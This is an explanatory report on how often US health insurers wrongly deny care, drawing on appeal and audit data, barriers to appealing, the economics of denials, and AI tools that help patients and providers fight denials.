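The wrongful denial rate is 9.3% if every unappealed denial was right and 97.8% if every one was wrong. Wrongful denials make up between 0.7% and 7.6% of all requests.

Even these limits assume that appeals are always decided correctly. A reversal that follows new paperwork doesn't necessarily mean the insurer was wrong at first, so the true rate could be below 9.3%. Some patients who lost their appeals may have deserved to win, so the rate could also be above 97.8%.

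People tend to appeal their stronger cases, so the share of wrong decisions among unappealed denials is probably below 80.7%. But the appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers still reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year. If patients had been appealing only the most obvious mistakes, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen. It didn't, so many unappealed denials would probably be overturned on appeal too, unless insurers started refusing different kinds of care over the same period.

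The success rate of appeals also varies widely with who decides them and what was denied. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser reversed 51.0%, although Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of their denials and might have been expected to pick the clearest mistakes. In traditional Medicare, patients and providers won 28.7% of appeals in 2022. They won 64% of those over medical equipment but only 22% of those over outpatient procedures. An overturn rate therefore reflects an organization's willingness to reverse its decisions as well as the accuracy of those decisions.

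### What the auditors found in the files

The best evidence on unappealed denials comes from a 2022 audit by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG). The auditors randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. According to a legal commentary co-written by Pandya, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained after the auditors dropped ineligible cases.

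Medical billing experts checked each file against the rule the insurer had cited. When the decision depended on medical necessity, a physician also read the records. If that physician thought the patient needed the treatment, the auditors counted the denial as a mistake only if a panel of three physicians agreed. One physician could usually uphold a denial alone, so this procedure probably missed some errors.

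The auditors estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, which would be about 85,000 refusals a year by these insurers. For refused payments the figure was 18%, or about 1.5 million a year. A simple random sample of 247 has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the true rate for refused requests could easily be 10% or 16%.

Many of the wrong refusals happened because the insurer had added its own condition. One insurer made a patient with a growth on the adrenal gland wait a year for a follow-up MRI because the growth was under 2 centimeters, a limit not in Medicare's rules. Another refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. HHS OIG could not say whether all such conditions broke the rules, because Medicare's guidance on them was vague. A later regulation, which has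 applied since 2024, bars insurers from being stricter than traditional Medicare.

The audit also found that some insurers had denied requests for lack of documents that were already in the file, which weakens the argument that reversals merely reflect late paperwork. One insurer asked for records of a patient's earlier use of Botox that the doctor had already sent. If the doctor had sent them again on appeal, a reversal would have looked like a response to new evidence.

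The audit and the appeals data both cover 2019, so they can be combined. Insurers reversed about 6% of that year's denials on appeal, while the auditors judged 13% wrong. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, appeals fixed fewer than half of the wrongful denials, and roughly one unappealed denial in 13 was wrong. If the same share of unappealed denials was wrong in 2024, the overall wrongful denial rate that year was about 16%. This is a rough estimate from one week of files, but it is well above 9.3% and far below 97.8%.

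### Nursing home admissions in 2024

That average probably combines very different rates for different kinds of care. In June 2026 HHS OIG published two reports on post-acute care requests that insurers had processed in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the reports cover 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). This time HHS OIG counted denials and appeals without reviewing the medical records, so its figures have the same bias as KFF's annual totals. KFF summarized the results by type of facility, and the last column here is its appeal rate multiplied by its overturn rate.

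| Requests to enter | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Insurers refused care and later reversed the decision for about 7% of applicants for inpatient rehabilitation and 8% of applicants for long-term acute care, compared with 2% for skilled nursing. Refusals of skilled nursing had by far the highest overturn rate, but insurers refused the other two kinds of care much more often.

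HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) says the 95% overturn rate indicates that insurers had initially refused some members necessary care. KFF suggests another possible reason for the rate. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the insurer's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to give in. It might then reverse some correct denials, but it might also refuse more requests than it could defend, knowing that few people will appeal.

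Patients who appealed waited about six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*.

Insurers objected that the data were old. Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage, told MedCity News (2026) that insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. That would reduce the number of wrongful denials, but it does not show how accurate the remaining denials are.

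### The "90% error rate"

The lawsuit over nH Predict made famous the claim that the model "has a 90% error rate." The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by Gene Lokken's estate and other patients, says UnitedHealth knows this. It bases the figure on the claim that insurers or federal judges reverse more than 90% of appealed denials. It makes that claim "upon information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for things their clients believe but cannot yet prove, and cites no source. It also says that only about 0.2% of members appeal.

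These two numbers are very weak evidence of how accurate the denials are. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. That would establish mistakes in 0.18% of denials, while the 99.8% that patients didn't appeal would remain unexamined.

The complaint's footnote cites a KFF study for the 0.2% appeal rate. That study covered plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, mostly to people too young for Medicare. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana uses the same figure. The 18% appeal rate for skilled nursing admissions is a closer match for nH Predict patients. If they also appealed 18% of their denials and won 90% of those appeals, 16% of all denials would be reversed, 90 times the share the complaint's numbers imply. The 0.2% figure makes the patients look more helpless, but it also makes the evidence against the insurer look weaker.

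Even an accurate overturn rate would not measure the tool's error. nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need, so its error is the difference between that estimate and the number of days the patient actually needs. Measuring it would require following everyone the tool assessed, including patients whose stays the insurer paid for in full. The estimate also passes through a case manager and a doctor before a denial. They could cut off many patients too early by treating a good estimate as a rigid deadline, or avoid harm by ignoring a bad one.

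The patients' own appeals also went worse than a 90% success rate would suggest. Of the first five people the complaint describes, only Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner won an appeal, and Kell then lost two more. Frank Perry lost four in 2023. These cases don't disprove the 90% figure, because people whose appeals succeed at once have less reason to sue. A lost appeal also doesn't prove that the denial was right. According to the complaint, Carol Clemens lost her appeal on December 29, 2023, went home five days later, and within a week was in the emergency room with a brain bleed after a fall.

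The number is still troubling because better evidence now points the same way. NaviHealth handled half of the skilled nursing requests in the 2026 report, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials when patients appealed. The figure was 99.7% at UnitedHealthcare, according to a letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) to the company's chief executive. When an insurer reverses almost every denial that patients appeal, those who did not appeal have little reason to trust that their own denials were correct.

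But these figures concern admission, while the lawsuit is mostly about stays the insurer cut short. In the July 2026 letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare for the missing numbers: how many patients received notices ending their coverage, how many appealed, how many won, and how many of those who won then got another notice. The overturn rate was 95% across all 19 insurers, so nH Predict cannot fully explain the reversals.

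### Rates from other systems

Audits can also count faults that have little to do with whether the claimant deserved the benefit. HHS OIG's *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply* estimated that 21% of a Medicaid plan's denials in 2023 broke a federal or state requirement. The most common faults were late notices and notices without contact information or in the wrong language. Those faults matter to someone who wants to appeal, but the denial itself may still be correct.

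| Decisions | Result | Method | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | Insurers reversed 9.3% of denials | Appeals | Mistakes that nobody appealed |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, June 2019 | 13% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules | Random sample | Evidence missing from the files |
| Medicare Advantage payments, June 2019 | 18% of denials were for bills that met the rules | Random sample | Evidence missing from the files |
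| Oregon Medicaid plan, 2023 | 21% of denials broke a requirement | Sample audit | Counts faulty notices, not just wrong refusals |
| Michigan fraud findings by computer alone | The state reversed 85% | Review of past cases | Many of those cleared had still been overpaid, according to the state |
| Michigan fraud findings by computer and staff | The state reversed 44% | Review of past cases | Clears people whose employers sent no records |
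| UK Child Benefit suspensions, 2025 | 59% of families were eligible or cleared | Follow-up of each case | Counts families who never replied as ineligible |
| Robodebt debts from averaged income | The whole method was unlawful | Legal review of the method | How many people really owed something |

The rows count different kinds of error, from false accusations of fraud to refusals of care that the rules covered, so they don't form a ranking. Several well-known systems, including Cigna's PxDx and SafeRent's scores, are missing because nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for them. WISeR is missing too, because the released records include the number of refusals but not how many were wrong.

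### Wrong compared with what?

People reviewing claims by hand make mistakes too, so a tool's error rate means little without theirs. The 2022 audit comes closest to providing that comparison. Most of the wrongly refused payments in its sample came from staff errors or badly programmed systems. In one case, a reviewer refused to pay for a cancer patient's radiation treatment because she had overlooked the approval in the file. In another, a program refused a $108 physical therapy bill because it had picked the wrong tax number for the provider. The fault went on producing refusals until the auditors asked about one of them, and the insurer said it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

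However, HHS OIG did not calculate separate error rates for people and software, so the 13% and 18% are combined rates for whatever mix insurers were using in 2019.

High reversal rates also predate the newest tools. From 2014 to 2016, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed. An earlier HHS OIG report noted that Medicare's own auditors had cited 56% of the contracts they examined in 2015 for inappropriate denials. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in 2019, so the tool cannot have caused those denials.

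The 2026 report found that NaviHealth refused 14% of skilled nursing requests, while insurers' own staff refused 11% and other contractors refused 9%. The gap was wider for people already living in nursing homes, whom NaviHealth refused nearly 50% more often than other Medicare Advantage insurers did, according to the Senate letter. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that NaviHealth also refused a higher share of requests for long-term acute care (73%) and inpatient rehabilitation (68%) than other reviewers.

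These comparisons are between companies, not between decisions made with and without software. Insurers that want strict reviews may be the ones that hire NaviHealth, and their patients may differ from those of other insurers. Financial incentives could also explain part of the gap. For-profit insurers generally refused more post-acute requests than nonprofit ones, and HHS OIG thought these incentives might be part of the reason (Snowbeck, 2026, *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*).

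A fair comparison would also count wrongful approvals, because a reviewer who approved everything would never issue a wrongful denial. AHIP, the health insurers' trade group, responded to the 2026 reports by citing HHS OIG's own older estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. Such payments are a real cost of reviewing too little, though they don't excuse refusing people who qualify.

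A study could isolate a tool's effect by randomly assigning similar requests to reviewers who see the software's recommendation and reviewers who don't, then having doctors judge both sets of decisions without knowing which group each came from. Almost nobody has done anything like this for the systems that refuse claims. MACPAC found no such comparison for Medicaid, and UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test of its automated process relied on the company's own validation.

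Better data are coming. Medicare is collecting prior authorization figures by type of service in a pilot this year and expects to require them from all plans in 2027, though KFF thinks it will be several years before anyone can use them. HHS OIG also wants Medicare to record which contractor handled each request. Neither change would require recording whether software recommended the denial.

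## Why do so few people appeal, and who gains from that?

An appeal can correct a wrongful denial, but most people don't file one, partly because of the process itself. Medicare has its own procedure, but when a doctor asks a private insurer to approve a scan for a patient under 65, the patient's rights come mainly from the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. CMS's *Coverage Appeals* (2025) explains these rights for advisers who help people use them.

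### From the letter to the outside reviewer

The insurer has 15 days to decide. If it refuses, it must send a letter with the diagnosis and treatment codes, the reason for the refusal, the standard it applied and instructions for appealing. It must also send its internal guideline for free if she asks. The guideline is worth requesting because her doctor would struggle to show that she meets the criteria without seeing them.

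She then has 180 days to file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider its own decision. She fills in the insurer's forms and adds any new evidence, such as a letter from her doctor. CMS advises keeping the denial letter, copies of everything she sends, and notes of every phone call, including the date, time, and the name and title of the person she spoke to. People who buy their own insurance get one round of internal appeal, while employer plans can have two.

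If the insurer refuses again, she has four months to request an external review by an independent organization, whose decision the insurer must accept. The review costs her at most $25, and she gets the fee back if she wins.

| Step | Who acts | Care not yet received | Bill for past care | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Insurer | 15 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Request internal appeal | Patient | 180 days | 180 days | Can be by phone |
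| Decide internal appeal | Insurer | 30 days, sometimes 45 | 60 days, sometimes 75 | 72 hours |
| Request external review | Patient | 4 months | 4 months | Can be at the same time as the internal appeal |
| Decide external review | Independent reviewer | 45 days | 45 days | 72 hours |

Even if she files each appeal as soon as she can, the process may take 90 days for the scan, or 135 days for a bill. If she takes all the time she is allowed for filing, it can take more than a year. The urgent route is much faster, but only for cases where waiting could seriously harm her health or leave her in severe pain.

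Patients who win can still suffer greatly while they wait. *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*, a Scholars Strategy Network summary of Miranda Yaver's research, describes Jessica, a woman with a rare immune deficiency. Her insurer refused the antibody therapy her doctor had prescribed because she had not yet had a sufficiently life-threatening infection. During the months of her appeal she took about a dozen courses of antibiotics, and she got the therapy only after asking her US senator for help.

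Many denials cannot go to an outside reviewer. External review covers disputes over medical judgment, certain surprise bills, and insurance that the company canceled retroactively. Only 5% of the reasons that insurers on the federal marketplace gave for denials in 2024 were about medical necessity, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Administrative reasons, such as missing information, made up 25%, and 36% fell under "other." A patient denied over a paperwork problem usually has to persuade the insurer itself.

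### Who appeals

Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the marketplace for people who don't get insurance through a job or a public program, refused about 85 million bills from in-network doctors and hospitals in 2024. Patients appealed about 263,000 of these, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. At least 5,881 cases went on to external review, roughly one for every 14,500 denials. KFF's count of denials leaves out bills that an insurer refused at first and paid when the doctor resubmitted them. Employer plans cover far more people, but the government has not made them publish comparable figures.

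Surveys suggest that people challenge denials much more often than the marketplace figures show. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, based on a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults, 21% said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care that a doctor had recommended for them or a relative. About half of them challenged the decision. The marketplace figures include every refused bill, even one for a blood test that the patient may never have heard about. Survey respondents are more likely to remember denials that mattered to them, and may count a few phone calls as an appeal.

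People who did not appeal mostly doubted that it would work or did not know how to start. Among people who had not appealed a prior authorization denial, 43% thought it would make no difference, 34% were unsure they had the right to appeal and 32% did not know whom to contact, according to AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026). In an earlier KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults, and 34% of those with marketplace plans, believed they had a right to an outside review.

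People also underestimate their chances of winning an appeal. Yaver, in *How Prior Authorization Drives Inequality in Health Care*, reports that most of the 1,340 adults she surveyed thought insurers reversed fewer than 20% of appealed denials, when the real figure was about half. Those who held this view were especially unlikely to appeal.

Some people pay because they fear what will happen while they dispute a bill. A man in his 30s told the Commonwealth Fund's researchers that he had paid for refused lab tests because he didn't understand how a dispute might affect his credit. Other patients said doctors' offices had threatened to send their bills to debt collectors before the insurer had decided the appeal.

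Income makes a difference too. In Yaver's survey, each $25,000 drop in household income was associated with a 3-percentage-point lower chance of appealing, so someone with a household income of $25,000 was 9 points less likely to appeal than someone with $100,000. Sicker patients were among the least likely to win. Michal Horný and his colleagues found a similar income pattern in 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019. According to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, households earning under $50,000 were less likely to have a denial contested, and less likely to win when it was. Horný suspects that people in low-paid jobs can't spend hours on the phone during work hours.

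His data do not show whether the patient or the doctor's office contested each denial, and the doctor's office often matters more. In *Variation in medical claim denials*, Weinreb and Landon (2026) found that insurers initially refused 13.6% of the amount billed by doctors who treat many low-income patients, compared with 9.2% for other doctors. The doctors with poorer patients also recovered less of the refused money, 46% compared with 51%. They may have fewer billing staff to correct and resubmit bills, though Weinreb and Landon could not rule out that these doctors also bill for more low-value care.

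### Hassle as a filter

The obstacles these patients describe resemble those people face when applying for public benefits. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, call them administrative burdens and divide them into three kinds of costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what help exists and who qualifies. Compliance costs are the time and work that forms and documents take. Psychological costs are the stress and loss of control that come with the process. Yaver applies these categories to insurance appeals, where a patient has to discover that she can appeal, gather the evidence, and keep going while she is ill.

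Economists have a defense of such burdens. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that an "ordeal," a burden that benefits nobody directly, can help a program reach the right people. In their example, one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another would gain only 10. If qualifying takes effort worth 11 units, the first person still applies and gains 89 overall, while the second doesn't apply. The program then has more money for people like the first. By this reasoning, patients who urgently need a treatment will appeal a denial, while those who only mildly want it will not.

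Nichols and Zeckhauser state that the argument holds only if the hassle burdens the wrong applicants substantially more than the right ones. Insurance appeals are often harder on the right ones, because the people who most need care have the least energy to argue about it. The hassle also sorts people by how much they stand to gain, which is different from whether the plan owes them the money. A patient may not think a $90 blood test is worth an afternoon on the phone, even if the plan fully covers it.

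The evidence on whether hassle screens out the right people is mixed. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* describes a field experiment with a cash-transfer program in Indonesia, which found that requiring people to apply can lead them to sort themselves by choosing whether to do so. But making the process a little harder mostly added to the burden on applicants. Waiting times would have had to triple, to nine hours or more, before the sorting improved detectably.

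When Arkansas imposed work requirements on some people on Medicaid, more than 17,000 lost their coverage, and researchers found that 95% of them were still eligible under the new rules, according to Moynihan in *Administrative Burdens Are Bad for Your Health*. They had not understood the process or could not manage it.

The federal audit of 2019 denials offers some support for the idea that hassle screens out weak insurance appeals. It implied that about one in 13 unappealed denials was wrong, so most people who did not appeal had weak claims. But at that rate, Medicare Advantage members left around 280,000 wrongful denials unchallenged in 2024, compared with about 380,000 that insurers reversed on appeal. Horný's results also suggest that hassle discourages some people with strong claims. If it had discouraged only poorer patients with weak claims, the poorer patients who persisted should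 have won more often than richer patients, but they won less often. Their claims may have been weaker to begin with, but they may also have had less help.

### What a wrong refusal is worth

A person who thinks only about money should appeal if

chance of winning × value of the claim > cost of appealing

Insurers reversed 80.7% of the Medicare Advantage denials that patients appealed in 2024, according to the KFF figures discussed earlier. At that rate, appealing a $2,000 denial is worth about $1,614 on average, enough to justify a lot of phone calls. Someone who thinks she has a 20% chance of winning would value the same appeal at $400. For a $100 claim, those values fall to $81 and $20, and many people would reasonably not appeal.

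Members appealed 11.5% of denials and won 80.7% of those appeals, so an insurer that wrongly refuses a $2,000 claim has about a 9.3% chance of having to pay it. It keeps the money the other 91% of the time, for an average gain of $1,814 per wrongful denial. To cancel that gain, a regulator would have to fine the insurer about $19,550, or 9.8 times the value of the claim, each time a patient won. A $2,000 fine would leave most of the gain in place.

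The result depends heavily on how many people appeal. This table keeps the claim at $2,000 and the success rate at 80.7%.

| Share of denials appealed | Share of the money the insurer keeps | Average gain per wrong refusal | Fine per reversal that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 91% | $1,814 | $19,550 |
| 20% | 84% | $1,677 | $10,390 |
| 50% | 60% | $1,193 | $2,960 |
| 100% | 19% | $386 | $480 |

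The second row is realistic, since members of CVS's plans already appealed 19.9% of their denials in 2024. The success rate might fall if more people appealed. If half of all denials were appealed and 60% of those appeals succeeded, the insurer would keep 70% of the money instead of 60%.

The 91% rests on several assumptions. The most important, that people with a wrongful denial are no more likely than anyone else to appeal or to win, is probably false. If all 380,000 reversals in 2024 corrected wrongful denials and patients left another 280,000 wrongful denials unchallenged, insurers would have kept about 42% of the money, and a fine of about $1,500 on a $2,000 claim would have been enough. But not every reversal corrected a mistake, so the true share is probably between 42% and 91%.

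The calculation also leaves out doctors who correct a refused bill and send it back. Weinreb and Landon counted these resubmissions and found that Medicare Advantage insurers eventually paid between 58% and 64% of the money they had first refused in 2019, depending on the type of care. For treatment that has already taken place, 91% is therefore much too high. The figure fits prior authorization better, because there is no bill to resubmit if the patient never gets the treatment, though a doctor can sometimes submit a new request.

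Finally, the calculation assumes that the insurer pays nothing extra when it loses, which is often close to the truth. Federal law limits what people in employer plans can recover, so a patient who proves that a denial was wrong may get only the benefit she was owed. But appeals take staff time, losing external reviews can lower a Medicare Advantage plan's star rating, and a patient who goes without treatment may need more expensive care later. KFF notes that some members of Congress have proposed penalizing insurers whose denials are overturned too often.

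### Who keeps the money

The money saved by unchallenged denials goes first to whoever would have paid the claim, either the insurer or, at many large companies, the employer. In the WISeR pilot, the vendor also takes a fee from refusals that stand. Some of the savings can reach other members too. Horný and Hoagland (2026) argue in *Health Insurance Claim Denials* that without denials, insurers would probably raise premiums to cover the higher costs. That is a good reason to refuse claims that a plan doesn't cover, but when a denial is wrong, the patient who didn't appeal is subsidizing other members' premiums.

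Having a financial incentive to refuse claims does not prove that insurers refuse them for that reason. League, Shepard and Wagner (2026), in *Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions*, studied bills to nearly all private insurers in Massachusetts from 2013 to 2020 and found that insurers refused 13% to 15% of the items billed. They refused cheap, routine services such as blood draws much more often than costly procedures, and did not single out sicker patients. Insurers trying mainly to cut costs would be expected to concentrate on expensive care and expensive patients.

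League and his colleagues attribute much of this to confusion over the different rules of many insurers. Some insurers almost always refuse to pay for services that others rarely refuse, but doctors bill them all in much the same way. About 28% of the refused items were for services that the insurer refused more than 80% of the time. The denial rate also rose by about 5 percentage points when patients changed insurers, partly because doctors billed the old one. Insurers and doctors both spend money sorting out this confusion, so neither has an obvious reason to want it.

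These findings, which concern bills rather than requests for approval, suggest that many denials are unintended. But if a faulty rule wrongly refuses thousands of small claims and few people complain, the insurer may not notice the mistake, and it would lose money by fixing it.

### When a review costs almost nothing

Reviewing a claim also costs money, which used to protect small claims. An insurer gains by checking one if

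chance of refusing it × share of the money kept × value of the claim > cost of the review

Suppose a human review costs $75, close to the most CVS expected to save in staff costs on each hospital or facility admission it approved automatically. If reviewers refuse one request in ten and the insurer keeps 91% of the money it refuses to pay, reviewing saves money only on claims above about $825. If software cuts the cost of a review to $1, that threshold falls to about $11.

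The patient's cost of appealing has not fallen in the same way, unless she has software of her own. A $150 claim that was once too small for the insurer to bother refusing may now be profitable to refuse, but it is still too small for her to fight over. Horný and Hoagland warn that automation could lead to a surge in borderline denials because insurers can now refuse a claim and reverse the decision later at much lower cost. Cigna's PxDx checked this kind of claim.

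Cheaper review makes approvals cheaper too, and insurers approve most requests. If software can clear an obvious case for $1, the insurer saves $74 and the patient gets an answer in seconds. By catching wrong codes and missing forms early, software could also prevent many of the administrative refusals in the marketplace figures. For expensive care that insurers already review, automation could mean faster approvals. The risk of new refusals is greatest for cheap, routine care that insurers used to pay for without checking.

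## Can claimants' own AI tools even the contest?

AI tools that help patients appeal insurance denials are no longer rare. Bryan Kopsick had taken an infusion called Remicade since he was 12 to control Crohn's disease, a painful bowel inflammation. Remicade costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, and when his insurance changed in January 2026, UnitedHealthcare wanted him to try cheaper drugs, according to Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026). PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes what appears to be the same case. The patient had an AI tool write his appeal, and the insurer reversed the denial before the end of the day, a speed PYMNTS calls rare.

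### From the denial letter to the appeal

A patient, relative or doctor's office uploads the denial letter, the insurance plan and any other relevant documents to software from Counterforce Health, a North Carolina nonprofit. The software analyzes the letter and searches the plan's terms, medical studies, treatment guidelines and appeal rules for support. It then drafts a letter citing what it found, which the patient can edit and send. Drafting takes under two minutes, according to HealthWell Foundation's *When Insurance Companies Say “No”* (2026). By contrast, an advocate at an arthritis clinic says in Health Care Un-Covered's *How AI Helped a Woman Overcome Health Insurance Company Gridlock* that she needs 10 to 25 hours to win one case, including time spent contacting employers and shaming insurers online.

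The quality of these tools depends on the material behind them. Holden Karau, a San Francisco software engineer, built the first version of Fight Health Insurance in 2023. She recalled in KFF Health News' *Fight Health Insurance* (2024) that it argued an insurer should cover a procedure because of the "llama llama virus," which does not exist. She then trained it on thousands of decisions by independent medical reviewers, which California publishes with the diagnosis, the treatment and the reasoning. Counterforce used similar rulings, along with billing codes and court filings from lawsuits over denials. Its co-founder, Neal Shah, said in CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials* that the tool has a 0% hallucination rate, but the article cites no test of this.

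Claimable, founded in 2023, drafts patients' insurance appeals with an AI model restricted to a curated collection of studies, insurance laws, past appeals and clinical policies. This makes invented facts less likely but limits the tool to 28 conditions and 90 treatments, PYMNTS reported. Its chief AI officer, Zach Veigulis, writes in *Revealed* that one AI drafts the appeal and another checks it, and that staff step in only if there is a problem. The patient may therefore be the only person who reads the letter before the insurer gets it. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School warns in Stateline's *AI vs. AI* that most patients could not tell whether such a letter misstates the medical facts.

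### Who pays, and what the success rates leave out

| | Counterforce Health | Fight Health Insurance | Claimable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the patient | Free | Free | $50 a case |
| Other money | Grants from the National Institutes of Health and the University of Pennsylvania | Medical practices, health systems and drugmakers buy a professional version | Investors and four drugmakers |
| Stated success rate | Over 70% | Only scattered reports of wins in late 2024 | About 75% |

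Drugmakers have a reason to pay for these tools, since a denied prescription for a branded drug is a lost sale. Their money will tend to steer the tools toward expensive drugs and away from the $150 blood test that few patients contest. Patients' data may also become a source of income. Shah told Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025) that he intends to keep Counterforce free for individuals, but it could eventually charge clinics and other companies and make use of its growing database of claims. Under Fight Health Insurance's privacy policy in 2024, anyone who bought the business could get its users' data. Karau suggested that users sign up with a temporary email address.

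Claimable's stated success rate was 80% in a pilot, according to HIT Consultant (2024). IBTimes UK's *Claimable* reported 85%, and Corridor Business Journal's *AI-powered platform helps patients fight denied insurance claims* reported 87%. By April 2026 the stated rate was about three in four among some 4,000 users, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog relaying Bloomberg's reporting.

Whether 75% is good depends on the comparison. ShiftShapers' *AI declares war on denials with Neal Shah* compares Counterforce's rate of over 70% with 40% to 50% nationally. But Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of appealed denials in 2024, while HealthCare.gov insurers reversed about a third. A fair benchmark would be the success rate of people who appealed the same kind of denial by the same insurer without the tool, but none of these companies' figures comes with that comparison.

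The letter may not be the reason a patient wins, either, because Claimable also writes to executives, politicians and journalists. In one case the insurer gave way within a day after Claimable contacted the patient's senator, the governor, the insurer's chief executive and Mark Cuban, a billionaire investor in Claimable. Cuban emailed the head of the patient's employer and posted about the case on LinkedIn. This kind of pressure works only while few patients use it, and its success doesn't show that the original denial broke the plan's rules.

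A success rate also leaves out the tools' most important possible effect, getting more people to appeal. For example, 12 of 100 patients with denials might appeal on their own, and 10 might win. If a free tool raised the number of appeals to 40 and 24 succeeded, the success rate would fall from 83% to 60%, but 14 more patients would get their treatment. A company that follows only its own users can't measure this effect, but researchers could do so by offering a tool to a random half of patients with new denials and comparing how many in each half got the care.

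### Strong arguments, wrong codes

In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) tested the quality of AI-written requests for prior authorization, not appeals. They gave three language models 45 invented cases without telling them the insurers' criteria. The models averaged between 11.7 and 12 points out of 12, and the researchers detected no invented medical facts in the 135 letters. Most letters got full marks, so the scoring may have been too easy to reveal subtler faults. A second check found that the letters often lacked billing codes or did not say how long the approval should last.

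For *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (2026), Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 write letters for 29 invented kidney patients. They rated the reasoning as strong in 26, but six letters had the wrong diagnosis code, usually because the model misjudged the stage of kidney disease. One letter cited a trial of an anemia drug to support a drug that lowers phosphate. Another cited evidence about the wrong drug, and a third linked to a page that would not open. The researchers did not send the letters to insurers, so the results don't show whether such letters win approvals.

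The models were best at medical argument and worst at paperwork, but insurers on HealthCare.gov rarely cite medical necessity when they deny a claim. Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old in Florida, learned 48 hours before back surgery that his insurer would not cover it. Appeals through his doctor failed, and so did a letter he wrote with a chatbot. Then Sheer Health, a company that combines AI with human staff, found a coding error in his records, and the insurer approved the surgery about three weeks later, Stateline reported.

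The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts for training models on coverage rules, notes that some reviewers barely consider appeal letters. It concludes that with such reviewers, generic or inaccurate letters do no harm, but accurate ones would be equally useless.

### What doctors and hospitals can predict

Doctors and hospitals also use AI against denials. *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) covers tools sold to insurers and to health care providers, 21 in all according to BenefitsPRO (2026). The researchers reviewed vendors' online offerings, published research and their own ethical assessments of tools at Stanford's hospitals. They did not test the tools' accuracy, and they describe evidence of effectiveness as "scarce."

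Besides quick approval of clear cases, they identified two benefits for the claimant's side. AI can complete requests before they go out, which matters because insurers can't see patients' records and rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare. It can also find the denials most worth appealing and draft the appeals, and Stanford uses it for both. In Stanford Medicine's *Michelle Mello on AI, Insurance Denials, and the Future of Health Policy* (2026), Mello explained that about half of appealed denials are overturned but the hospital doesn't have enough staff to appeal every denial.

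Choosing cases this way can repeat past errors, because Mello and her co-authors' warning about models trained on past decisions applies to the hospital's models as well as the insurer's. If an insurer concedes appeals over knee scans but fights every one over nerve implants, a tool trained on that record will rank implant appeals low. The hospital will then stop appealing implant denials, even wrongful ones, and the insurer will have benefited from fighting the appeals. A model that predicted whether an appeal deserves to win under the law and the plan, as the coverage corpus's makers propose, would avoid this.

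Other tools try to predict a refusal before the doctor sends the bill. Jadoon, Miakhil and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, developed one using bills from 123 doctors and other clinicians to a single insurer, mostly from a few states. The data contained 678,881 lines, each for one service, and the insurer had refused 31.9% of them. They trained the model on bills created before July 21, 2023 and tested it on 139,615 later lines, of which the insurer had refused about 46,100.

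The model was right 79% of the time, compared with 67% for simply guessing that the insurer would pay every line. Its practical value depends on how many lines the office has time to check:

| Share of lines checked before billing | Refusals caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23,189 (50%) | 4,734 |
| 30% | 30,565 (66%) | 11,319 |
| 38% | 34,850 (76%) | 17,574 |

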